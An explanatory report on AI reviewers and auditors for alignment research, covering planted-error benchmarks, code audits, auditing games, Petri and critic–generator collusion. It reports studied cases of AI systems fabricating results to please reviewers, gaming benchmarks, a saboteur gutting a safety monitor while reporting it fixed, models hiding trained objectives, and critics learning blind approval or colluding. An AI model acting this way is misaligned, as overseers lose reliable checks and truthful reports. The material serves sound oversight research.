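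Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, separated the effects of the model, the prompt and the tools. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints and tested twelve AI reviewers, one of them only on the astrophysics papers. When the prompt only asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37% but improved GPT-5.5's by only one percentage point. On the machine-learning papers, the same instructions helped both models considerably.

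Instructions also determined whether an agent used its tools. When asked for a referee report, Claude Code, a coding agent that could run programs and download papers, only read the paper and replied, and it caught 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran its own checks and caught 61%.

Even then, it never opened a cited paper to check whether the paper supported the claim. The team's own reviewer, Skepthical, must open the cited papers. It caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew more of that literature. No model will already know the results that other agents wrote up last week, so a reviewer of automated alignment research should also have to open the cited papers.

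### Errors that survive a first check

When an agent checks its own work first, an outside reviewer gets only the errors the agent missed. The way Xi and colleagues built the FLAWS benchmark resembles this situation.

The researchers started with papers accepted at ICML 2025. A model listed each paper's main claims and then changed the text to invalidate one of them, editing several passages if necessary to keep the paper coherent. A fresh copy of the same model then looked for the error, and the researchers discarded any error it found. After this and other filters, 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT 5 remained. The finished benchmark has 713 papers, each with one planted error.

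Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT 5 did best, listing the error for 39% of the papers. It ranked the error among its first three passages for 19% and first for only 9%. A researcher who reads only the top of the list would therefore miss most of the errors it found.

The filters removed the easy errors, so these figures do not estimate recall on ordinary ones. GPT 5 found none of its own errors during filtering but found 31% of them in the main test, slightly more than any other model. Unlike the filtering, the main test used finished PDFs and more lenient scoring. But some of the first misses were probably due to chance, and a second search by the same model can catch those. Litvak's repeated runs found nothing new, so the benefit of a second search may depend on the errors and the prompt.

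### Naming the error

A reviewer can reject flawed work for the wrong reason, so *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) asked models first to say whether a solution was flawed and then to describe the flaw, and scored the two answers separately. The solutions were long, covered fields such as medicine, science and programming, and had errors marked by experts. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at describing the flaws.

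The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. The researchers showed models arguments about whether a program was correct. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was flawed, the best model identified the flaw in 40% of arguments, compared with 77% for a broader set of flawed arguments. Human experts identified 26% and 60%, respectively. This is worrying for safety research, where a reviewer may already believe that a model is safe and so check a bad argument for its safety less carefully. But experts disagreed about how to describe these flaws, so some of the low scores may reflect ambiguity.

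### How people compare

In the trials described at the start of this report, human reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. The best AI reviewers in the tests by Litvak and by Zubeldia and colleagues caught about 70% or more. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the human trials used different manuscripts and errors. Human reviewers also have limited time and may stop once they have found enough to reject a paper, whereas an AI reviewer can list 50 problems for less than a dollar.

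Recchia and colleagues compared models with clinicians more directly. On flawed answers to medical questions, one clinician correctly described the error in 34% of cases and the best model in 80%. The errors came from models, which makes the result more relevant to AI-written research, but a single clinician is a weak baseline. In another test, on explanations about surgery, three clinicians identified 85% of the errors by vote and the best model identified 82%. The clinicians' score comes from only 39 flawed sentences, so the difference means little.

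### False alarms and published papers

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on the unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. That figure covers only definite claims of error, and flags that the judges found ambiguous did not count as false. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The team judged the mathematics flags with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured that reviewer.

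In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that disagree, and flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. People checked the flags. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the researchers checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices can't fully explain the increase.

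To estimate precision, the researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%). They rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive. One paper on control theory used a step that is invalid for a policy that always picks a single action, and the mistake undermined three of its four main theoretical results. Many false alarms came from misreading the PDF. In one case, the text-extraction software dropped a square root, which made a correct formula look wrong.

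The checker's precision may differ somewhat on other papers, because all 60 of these had at least one flag that it rated as substantive. The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, and they judged claims it had already made. The previous section's experiments suggest that such claims can sway a reader, though a wrong formula is easier to verify than most of the questions in those experiments.

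### Estimating the errors nobody found

In ordinary research, nobody knows how many errors there are to find, but two reviewers' lists can provide an estimate. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 real errors in a set of papers, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. Together they have found 70. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all errors, then its 50 finds imply a total of 75:

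estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. For the papers, this method gives an estimate of only five remaining errors.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. If the same errors are easy for both reviewers to find, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The table shows how this affects the estimate when there are actually 100 errors and the reviewers still find 60 and 50 of them.

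| Error correlation | On both lists | Found by either | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Really unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.41 | 40 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.82 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The middle row matches the example above. Its correlation is close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured between AI judges, and would leave 30 errors instead of five. In the last row, the second reviewer finds nothing that the first one missed, so 40 errors remain in papers that look fully checked.

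Litvak's results can be used to check the method, because he knew the true number of errors. The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught 57. The two commercial tools added only two errors to the models' 91, so the models also caught at least 55 of Refine.ink's 57. The estimated total is then at most 94 (91 × 57 / 55), which would leave about one error unfound, but seven actually remained.

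Modest overlap between reviewers' findings doesn't rule out this problem. In one comparison of three reviewers, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that only 32% of the errors caught by at least one reviewer were caught by all three. This is a good reason to pool their reviews. But an error that no reviewer can recognise appears on none of their lists, so it doesn't affect the overlap.

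Another method corrects the error count using the checker's recall on planted errors. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and their checker caught 60% of them. If it flags 4.7 mistakes per paper, 83% of those are real, and it also catches 60% of all real mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes. Litvak suggests doing this separately for each type of error, so that each detected error of a type with 10% recall would count as ten. He adds that this fails for any type that no system can catch. The method also requires planted errors to be about as hard to find as real ones.

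### How planted errors differ from real ones

Planted errors can be too easy to catch because the rest of the paper still fits the original text. If an experimenter changes "halved" to "doubled" in an abstract, the results section will contradict it, and a reviewer can notice this without understanding the subject. Several kinds of error in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues can be caught this way, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. An author who misunderstands a method, however, will usually apply the mistake consistently, leaving no contradiction to notice.

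Experimenters can also make planted errors harder than typical ones, as Xi and colleagues did by removing errors that a model had found. The mix of errors also affects recall. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of numerical errors and 20% of flaws in experimental design. Its recall would be 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but only 26% on real papers if nine tenths of their serious errors were design flaws and the rest were numerical. Litvak spread his errors evenly over the categories and says that nobody knows the real distribution, even for psychology.

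A planted-error test is a good way to compare two reviewers or to find out which types of error a reviewer misses. If the planted errors are valid, a low score on one type is clear evidence of a weakness, but a high score is weaker evidence of skill because real errors of that type may be harder to spot.

### Missing evidence in alignment papers

Many of the most serious flaws in alignment research are omissions. Suppose a team trains a model on examples of honest behaviour and finds that it lies less often, but never trains another copy on the same amount of unrelated text as a control. Every number in the paper is correct, but any further training might have had the same effect.

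When a measure doesn't track its target, the flaw can also look like an omission. A paper may report that a model answered honestly in 95% of test scenarios without giving evidence that the score predicts honesty elsewhere. Its conclusion can then be wrong even if everything it reports is true. Similarly, a red-teaming paper may describe five behaviours and leave out fifteen others that the team tried. This resembles the missing disclosures that every system overlooked in Litvak's test.

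Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls from their test because such flaws generally lack a clear right answer. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in evaluations, which are more similar to missing controls, and their staged system caught 75% of them. But a model trained on thousands of machine-learning papers has learned which comparisons they usually include. The team planning the forthcoming Alignment journal notes that alignment research has few settled methodological conventions, so checks designed for other fields would transfer poorly. The team expects AI to be more useful for finding low-level mistakes that an expert can quickly confirm.

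A checklist could help by telling the reviewer what to look for, such as a control for the effect of extra training. It could also produce many false alarms, because a reviewer can ask for another control in any paper. A fair test would take alignment papers that include a good control, remove every trace of it from one copy, and show the reviewer the original and the altered copy separately. The reviewer would get credit only if it objected to the altered copy and not to the original. This is harder than the task in *Tampered ML*, where models compared two designs side by side.

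### Papers written for the reviewer

In all of these tests, the experimenter altered a paper written for human readers. A generator that learns from an AI reviewer's verdicts could learn to write for that reviewer instead. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers have given fabricated papers acceptance-level scores, in some cases despite having raised concerns about the papers' integrity. It also cites evidence that rewording a paper can change its score even when the content stays the same.

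A developer who uses AI reviews to filter alignment research should act on the specific flaws listed in the reviews and give little weight to the score. A reviewer's recall on planted errors doesn't measure how well it would resist persuasive writing, because inserting a mistake into an honest paper doesn't make the rest of the paper more persuasive.

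## Tests of AI auditors that read code, logs and models

If two teams submit identical papers, but one ran the experiments and the other made up the numbers, a reviewer that reads only the text has to give both the same verdict, however capable it is. It can catch an invented result that contradicts something else in the paper, but someone who fabricates results carefully will avoid such contradictions.

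*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated research system that takes a published machine-learning paper and its code, looks for an improvement, runs experiments until it beats the original method, and writes a paper about it. When an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose.

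Telling the agent not to invent data didn't stop it from doing so. Giving it a detailed summary of the real results helped more, but when the researchers compared the finished papers with the code and results, they still found descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. These were often in side analyses, where even a human reviewer could easily overlook them. DeepReviewer, an openly available AI reviewer, nevertheless scored the system's papers at 5.75, compared with 3.30 or less for papers from three earlier systems.

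A false result can also come from code that really ran. In one task, a model had to tell images of familiar kinds from images of unfamiliar kinds. The usual test code feeds in images in batches that each contain only one of the two. The agent wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch, which revealed information about the answer. The measured performance improved, and rerunning the code would have reproduced the improvement. Miyai and colleagues think a human expert would spot this at once, but their agent often produced such invalid solutions.

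### An audit with the files open

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran an AI research system for 417 hours. It wrote 166 machine-learning papers, at about $1,120 each, and stored its plans, code, logs and raw results with them. Volunteers with reviewing experience wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. They had to score each paper and check its claims against the stored files for eight kinds of problem.

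The reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers (28% of those they read). The table shows what they described in their comments, sorted into categories by a language model. The table's percentages are shares of reviews, so a paper with three reviews can count three times.

| Problem | Reviews that described it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
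| Flawed experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
| Internal contradictions | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Faulty language or reasoning | 31 (11.0%) | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Invented results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 (2.5%) | 3 |
| False novelty | 5 (1.8%) | 1 |

Some papers contained invented results even though the system was supposed to trace every number back to its source before finishing. Most of the design problems didn't count as violations, because a poor comparison is often only a weakness in the design.

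Tang and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that this kind of audit reliably catches the most serious problems, because nobody knows how many problems the reviewers missed. The 47 violations were spread over 39 papers, so at most eight papers received more than one. But about two thirds of all the papers had two or three reviewers, so it was probably common for one reviewer to record a violation and another, with the same files, to record none. Some of the reviewers who recorded none may have seen the problem and thought it less serious.

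An AI reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.0 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.2. The AI reviewer could just be more lenient in general, so the gap doesn't show how much the files contributed.

### Auditing a research claim

In that study, 55 human auditors reviewed 140 papers. An AI auditor with the same files could check far more. The training method described earlier seemed to halve deception, but 300 of its 500 test scenarios were also in the training data.

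The auditor would start by checking that the code does what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested this on 92 real mismatches, collected from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers. In one, the paper described adjusting a network's signals with two learned values, but the code first mapped both values into the range from 0 to 1. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of the mismatches. Models had particular trouble with steps that the paper left out, with long inputs, and with papers that, like new alignment research, weren't in their training data.

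In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) think models miss steps that the paper omits because they start from the paper's claims and look for the code that matches each one. They had some agents work from the paper to the code and others from the code to the paper. On the same collection of mismatches, this raised recall from 58.7% for a single GPT-5.4 agent to 75.0%, but lowered precision from 91.5% to 74.2%. With 92 mismatches, these rates correspond to 54 finds and 5 false alarms for the single agent, and 69 finds and 24 false alarms for the group.

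The additional false alarms had two main sources. Agents working from the paper read details into vague claims, then objected when the code didn't match those details. Agents working from the code reported trivial steps that no paper would mention. Liu and colleagues added filters for trivial findings and a round of negotiation between the agents, and report that the finished system did better than all the simpler ones.

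Code that matches its paper can still be wrong. For example, if a paper accurately described the batch adjustment that Miyai and colleagues found, the paper and code would match. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs from their collection because a bug is a fault whatever the paper says.

After matching, the auditor would try to reproduce the main number. This exposes invented results if the auditor has the data, enough computing power and the original settings. In the deception example, the rerun would again show the number of lies falling from 100 to 50, because the leak is still there. The auditor would therefore then search the training data for the test scenarios.

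Finally, it would look for runs that the team didn't report. Suppose a method has no effect, so a model still tells an average of 100 lies in 500 scenarios after training. If each scenario independently has a 20% chance of producing a lie, the count will typically be about 9 above or below 100. A team that trains 20 versions and reports only the best would get about 83 lies, which would look like a 17% improvement. Rerunning that version with the same random seed could reproduce the 83 exactly, but with a new seed the count would probably go back to around 100.

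Logs can show how many versions the team trained, but only if they're complete. An agent that both runs the experiments and writes the record can leave out failures. FARS makes this harder by using a separate program to give the agent one experiment at a time and check that the expected outputs exist.

These tests measure success rates only for matching, since neither SciCoQA nor Dude covers the other steps. The closest evidence on checking whether a run succeeded is the study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, in which verifiers with execution logs found nearly all of the planted execution failures. Finding those failures is easier than finding a run that someone left out of the logs.

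### Auditing games

Some claims are about a trained model, for example that it has no hidden objective. An auditor can't check such a claim by searching a file, because the model may behave differently in situations that nobody has tried. Researchers test auditors of models with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and the auditor has to find it without being told what it is.

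In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of human researchers audited a model, and three found its hidden objective. But expert auditors are scarce, and each can do a given audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can repeat an audit from scratch as often as necessary.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested three kinds of agent. One investigated the model from the earlier game by talking to it, searching the training data and examining the model's internals. It found the objective in 13% of single runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

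If runs succeeded independently, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. Pooling helps less than this if the runs reach the same wrong conclusion, or if the agent that combines them fails to identify the correct one. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so success rates may be lower on a new game.

The other two agents had narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The second held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

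One game provides little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, with four versions of a Llama model for each of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

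With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. Even in a successful run, most of the agent's ten guesses may be wrong, so a developer would still have to check which one is right.

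How the researchers trained the target also made a large difference. Some models learned a behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and then received training that penalised confessions. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a dangerous future model would resemble, so the average over all 56 models isn't an estimate of how often an auditor would catch one.

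The agent sometimes failed even when a tool gave it the right evidence. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues note that thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking whether evidence supports it. The auditor, Haiku, is a small model, and stronger auditors may do better.

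### How Petri works

To look for flaws that nobody planted, researchers often use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a *scenario* in ordinary language. For example, the model under test works as an agent at a fictional company and comes across evidence of wrongdoing in its files.
2. An *auditor* model plans the test and simulates everything around the model, including the users, the tools and the results that the tools return. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different.
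3. The *target*, which is the model under test, replies and uses the simulated tools until the auditor ends the conversation.
4. A *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other behaviours. People then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The first release covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Reading the transcripts was important because some models' attempts to report their company to outsiders were not always responses to serious harm. When the researchers varied the scenario, models sometimes tried to report the company even when it was only dumping clean water into the ocean.

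A model may also notice that it's in a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and made the scenarios more realistic. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed signs of recognising a test. The measure counts only cases where a model said it recognised a test, so it would miss unspoken suspicions. The new scenarios also hid the opportunity to misbehave among ordinary material, and some models overlooked it as a result.

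Later work gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code to build its scenarios from. Anthropic reports that this raised the auditor's win rate in realism comparisons from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company can trust its results.

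In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of audit on three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, which someone guessing at random would do one time in 32.

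The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but combining the results hid the evidence. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 each score 0.9 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rises by less than 0.01. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It deleted the patterns the monitor searched for, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

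The game was easier because these saboteurs had not learned to hide, but harder because the two harmless models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. If the comparison had been with a released model, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. Developers using Petri should look at the worst transcripts as well as the average score, because a model that sabotages one task in a hundred can still have a good average.

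### Running a check and giving an opinion

Petri runs the target model in a conversation, so the transcript records what the model did in that scenario. An AI judge then gives an opinion on the transcript, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other AI critic. Petri 2.0 uses judges from three developers, which should reduce models' favouritism towards their own family but will not remove errors that all three share.

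Ding and colleagues rank ways of checking research claims by strength. Formal proof checkers such as Lean come first, followed by tests that run code and by physical experiments, with a model's own opinion near the bottom. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the agent's correct results from flawed ones.

A check that runs something usually shares fewer errors with the generator because its result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A program that compares the test data with the training data will find the 300 shared scenarios even if the generator and a similar critic would both miss the leak. In the earlier example, correlated misses cut a critic's recall from 70% to 34%, a loss that an independent check avoids.

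This advantage can disappear if the generator has already run the same check. Suppose it searched for exact matches and removed them before testing the model. Any remaining leaks are reworded, so an auditor that repeats the search will find none of them. The auditor should use a different method, such as searching for scenarios with similar meaning.

Someone also has to choose which checks to run, and shared errors can affect that choice. In AuditBench, agents given a tool for having the target model continue plain text never used it in two thirds of the runs. A developer can avoid some of these errors by running a fixed set of checks on every paper, such as a search for leaked data and a rerun with a new seed, whether or not the auditor thinks they're necessary. But a fixed set covers only the flaws that somebody has already thought of.

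The result of a check also needs interpretation. Ding and colleagues describe how A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of materials and critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. The experiments had taken place, but the claim about what they produced also depended on how the laboratory interpreted its measurements.

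## Whether critics collude with the models they check

A critic can also fail by approving work that it had good reason to reject. In the earlier example of the paper on deception, test scenarios had leaked into the training data. An AI auditor might miss the leak and approve the paper because it shares the generator's blind spot. It might lack access to the training data but approve the paper anyway, because its past refusals to approve unchecked work were counted as mistakes. Or it might find the leak and not report it, because the paper serves a goal that the auditor shares with the generator.

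A critic and a generator can share a blind spot without any motive, whereas approval learned from rewards and deliberate coordination are both forms of collusion. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a critic from another company may not have the generator's blind spot, but it can learn the same habit of approval if developers reward it in the same way.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

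A common objection to checking AI with AI is that very capable systems would all collude against people. Drexler (2019) replied in *Reframing Superintelligence* that this depends on how people set the systems up. His argument, restated in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), rests on six conditions.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
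| A plan that works even if some systems stay out | A plan that fails if one system stays out |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and conflicting aims |
| Free communication | Few and limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others can't observe |
| Shared knowledge of all these circumstances | No such shared knowledge |

Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to prefer the right-hand column anyway. Several different systems competing to propose answers should give better results than one. Critics with different training catch more bad answers, and any one of them might expose collusion. Each system needs only the information for its own task, and a fixed model can handle each question with no memory of earlier ones.

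Suppose ten critics read a dangerous paper and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one reports it. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance stays at 30%. But ten independent critics also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of sound papers, 40% of sound papers will be flagged by at least one critic, so people need a quick way to check the reports.

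Sceptics reply that this underestimates systems much more capable than people. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, they have a strong reason to find a way to cooperate, possibly one nobody anticipated. Each might predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return.

A critic and the model it checks could collude even if they had different aims. Suppose two systems compete for a resource that each values at 1, and people will switch both off unless the systems cover for each other. If they cover for each other and then toss a coin for the resource, each can expect 0.5, compared with 0 if switched off. The incentive to collude disappears only if their interests are exactly opposed, so that each counts the other's gain as an equal loss. The coin toss is then worth 0 to both, the same as being switched off.

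Some of the conditions are hard to meet with language models. They learn from much of the same text, so they share a lot of knowledge about their situation. Models that work over the internet also have many ways to communicate. Using more models may not always make collusion harder. Among people, authoritarian rulers tend to keep their inner circles small because plotters in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup.

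Drexler claims only that people can build arrangements in which collusion fails, so an arrangement that makes collusion likely doesn't refute him. But a developer has to know which kind she has built. A single critic meets few of his conditions for preventing collusion if it reads the same generator's papers for months, remembers every verdict, and was trained on mostly the same text as the generator.

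### Opposing the critic's interests to the generator's

Developers can reward a critic and the model it checks in ways that give them opposing interests. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate between AIs in which one debater's gain is always the other's loss.

Two agents gain nothing by trading favours when their rewards are exactly opposed. Suppose they take turns as generator and critic. If both earn a point whenever work passes, they can approve everything and each earn a point per round. If only one can win each round, a critic that lets a flaw pass gives up a point, and its partner can at most give that point back later. Irving and colleagues therefore argue that remembering earlier debates doesn't change the best strategy.

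If both agents were rewarded when both are honest, they could earn the reward by telling lies that fit together, as Irving and colleagues warn, because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance.

*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post, applies opposed rewards to a generator and a critic. The critic gets 1 point and the generator gets 0 if the critic convinces the judge that an answer has a flaw. Otherwise the generator gets the point. The post argues that a sensible-looking change, such as penalising both sides for leaving the judge confused, can break this scheme.

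Suppose a critic finds a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. If it stays silent, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it describes the flaw, it confuses the judge 10% of the time, and otherwise has a 55% chance of winning. If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a point, the critic expects 0.545 points for describing the flaw and 0.5 for staying silent. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the critic expects only 0.495 points for describing the flaw, so it does better by staying silent.

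Rewarding the critic for finding flaws also gives it an incentive to invent flaws that the judge will believe. The post's remedy is to let the generator respond. In the debate experiments described earlier, hearing the other side sometimes helped human judges and sometimes made no difference, so how well this safeguard works depends on the judge.

Opposed rewards in training may also fail to produce opposed aims. During training, persuading the judge and having a high score in the results file always go together, so a model could learn to care about either one. A generator and a critic that both learned to care about the file could cooperate to alter it so that both appear to win. Commenters on the post raise this kind of problem, and one adds that even agents with exactly opposed aims can cooperate if they disagree about the facts. For example, if a man thinks a box contains chocolates and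 his enemy thinks it contains poison, both will want the man to eat what is inside.

Irving and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur without the agents sharing an aim. Two agents might become honest, lose their skill at pointing out lies because they no longer need it, and then be unable to rebut an agent that goes back to lying. Planted errors could help prevent this by giving a critic something to find even when the generator is honest.

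Whether opposed rewards work therefore depends on how training turns out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines what a developer would have to show. Among other things, training must have come close to an equilibrium, where neither side could do much better by changing its strategy, and the human judgements used in training must reliably reward correct answers.

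### Copies that don't communicate

A generator and a critic that run on the same model may side with each other without communicating. Suppose two copies of the model review each other's work, both pieces of work have a flaw, and each copy earns points as follows.

| | The other copy reports | The other copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| This copy reports | 1 | 3 |
| This copy stays silent | 0 | 2 |

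A copy earns one point more by reporting, whatever the other copy does. But two copies in equivalent situations will usually either both report or both stay silent. A copy that takes this into account stays silent, because it earns 2 points if both stay silent and 1 if both report.

This argument is theoretical and assumes that a critic reasons about what its copies would do. Copies may also favour each other without such reasoning. A model's preference for text like its own can make it lenient towards a copy's work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites evidence that models from the same family more often settle on the same choice when they can't communicate.

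Blocking messages between copies is therefore not enough. A developer can also make the copies' situations less alike, for example by giving the critic different instructions and material. The developer should count the verdicts of several copies as one source of evidence.

### A game that teaches blind approval

Experiments have produced clearer evidence that critics learn from rewards to approve work than that they deliberately coordinate with the models they check. The main experiment is a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed in 2026. Cahyono and Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe and reuse it.

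Two agents play ten episodes together. In each episode, both complete their own task, such as looking for a bug in a piece of code, and then judge each other's answer. An agent may accept its peer's answer only after receiving the complete log of the peer's work, and must otherwise reject it. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters. The log never fits, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

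The agents' score does not depend on whether they follow the rule. Both agents earn 10 points for each of the two verdicts that accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. After each episode, they learn whether their verdicts were right and write a private note for later episodes. Their instructions are to earn as many points as possible while following the rule.

Across ten models, 93.6% of runs included at least one episode in which both agents accepted work without the log, though never the first episode. In one run that Luo and colleagues describe, an agent followed the rule and rejected an answer, then learned that the answer had been correct. It followed the rule again, with the same result. By the fourth episode, it had written in its notes that it shouldn't automatically reject work when the log is missing. It then accepted an answer and learned that its verdict was right. Its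 peer had drawn the same conclusion, and from then on they approved each other's work without checking it.

The private notes seem to affect whether agents accept without a log. In the original runs, 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first did so. Among agents that were still rejecting, 64% accepted in the next episode after writing such a note, compared with 11% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding figures were 97% and 0%.

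In 36 of the 45 pairs that Cahyono studied, the collusion began when an agent privately relaxed the rule. The other nine pairs began colluding after agreeing to it in their messages. Even these agreements resembled practical arrangements more than conspiracies. One Gemini agent proposed that, since the full logs couldn't be sent, the pair should accept conclusions that seemed reasonable.

### Why blind approval pays

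Luo and colleagues explain the agents' behaviour with a calculation. If the peer is right with probability *p* and the agent has no evidence about the current answer, accepting earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*). In their runs, the peer was right about 87% of the time, so accepting earned about 8.7 points, while rejecting, as the rule required, earned about 1.3.

Both agents receive the same total, so their interests are identical, whereas Irving and colleagues recommend opposed interests. But the pressure to approve doesn't depend on the shared total, because an agent that earned points only for its own verdicts would face the same choice between 8.7 and 1.3.

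An obvious remedy is to punish the approval of wrong answers more heavily. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the answer is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, where λ is an extra penalty, while rejecting earns −1 if the answer is correct and +1 if it is wrong. The average rewards are then:

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Accepting gives a higher expected reward when λ is below (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). The table shows how quickly this limit rises as the peer improves.

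| Peer is right | Blind approval pays unless the penalty exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 2.7 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A penalty that works for a mediocre generator therefore stops working when the generator improves. A developer could set a very large penalty from the start, but rare wrong answers would then dominate the training signal and make it noisy. The developer would also have to know how often the generator is right, which is hard to measure when people can't easily judge its work.

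The agents' reasoning is sensible, since an answer from a peer that is usually right is probably right. But their approval no longer gives any information about whether the work is correct. If a checker accepts everything, 13% of the approved work is wrong, the same share as if nobody had checked it.

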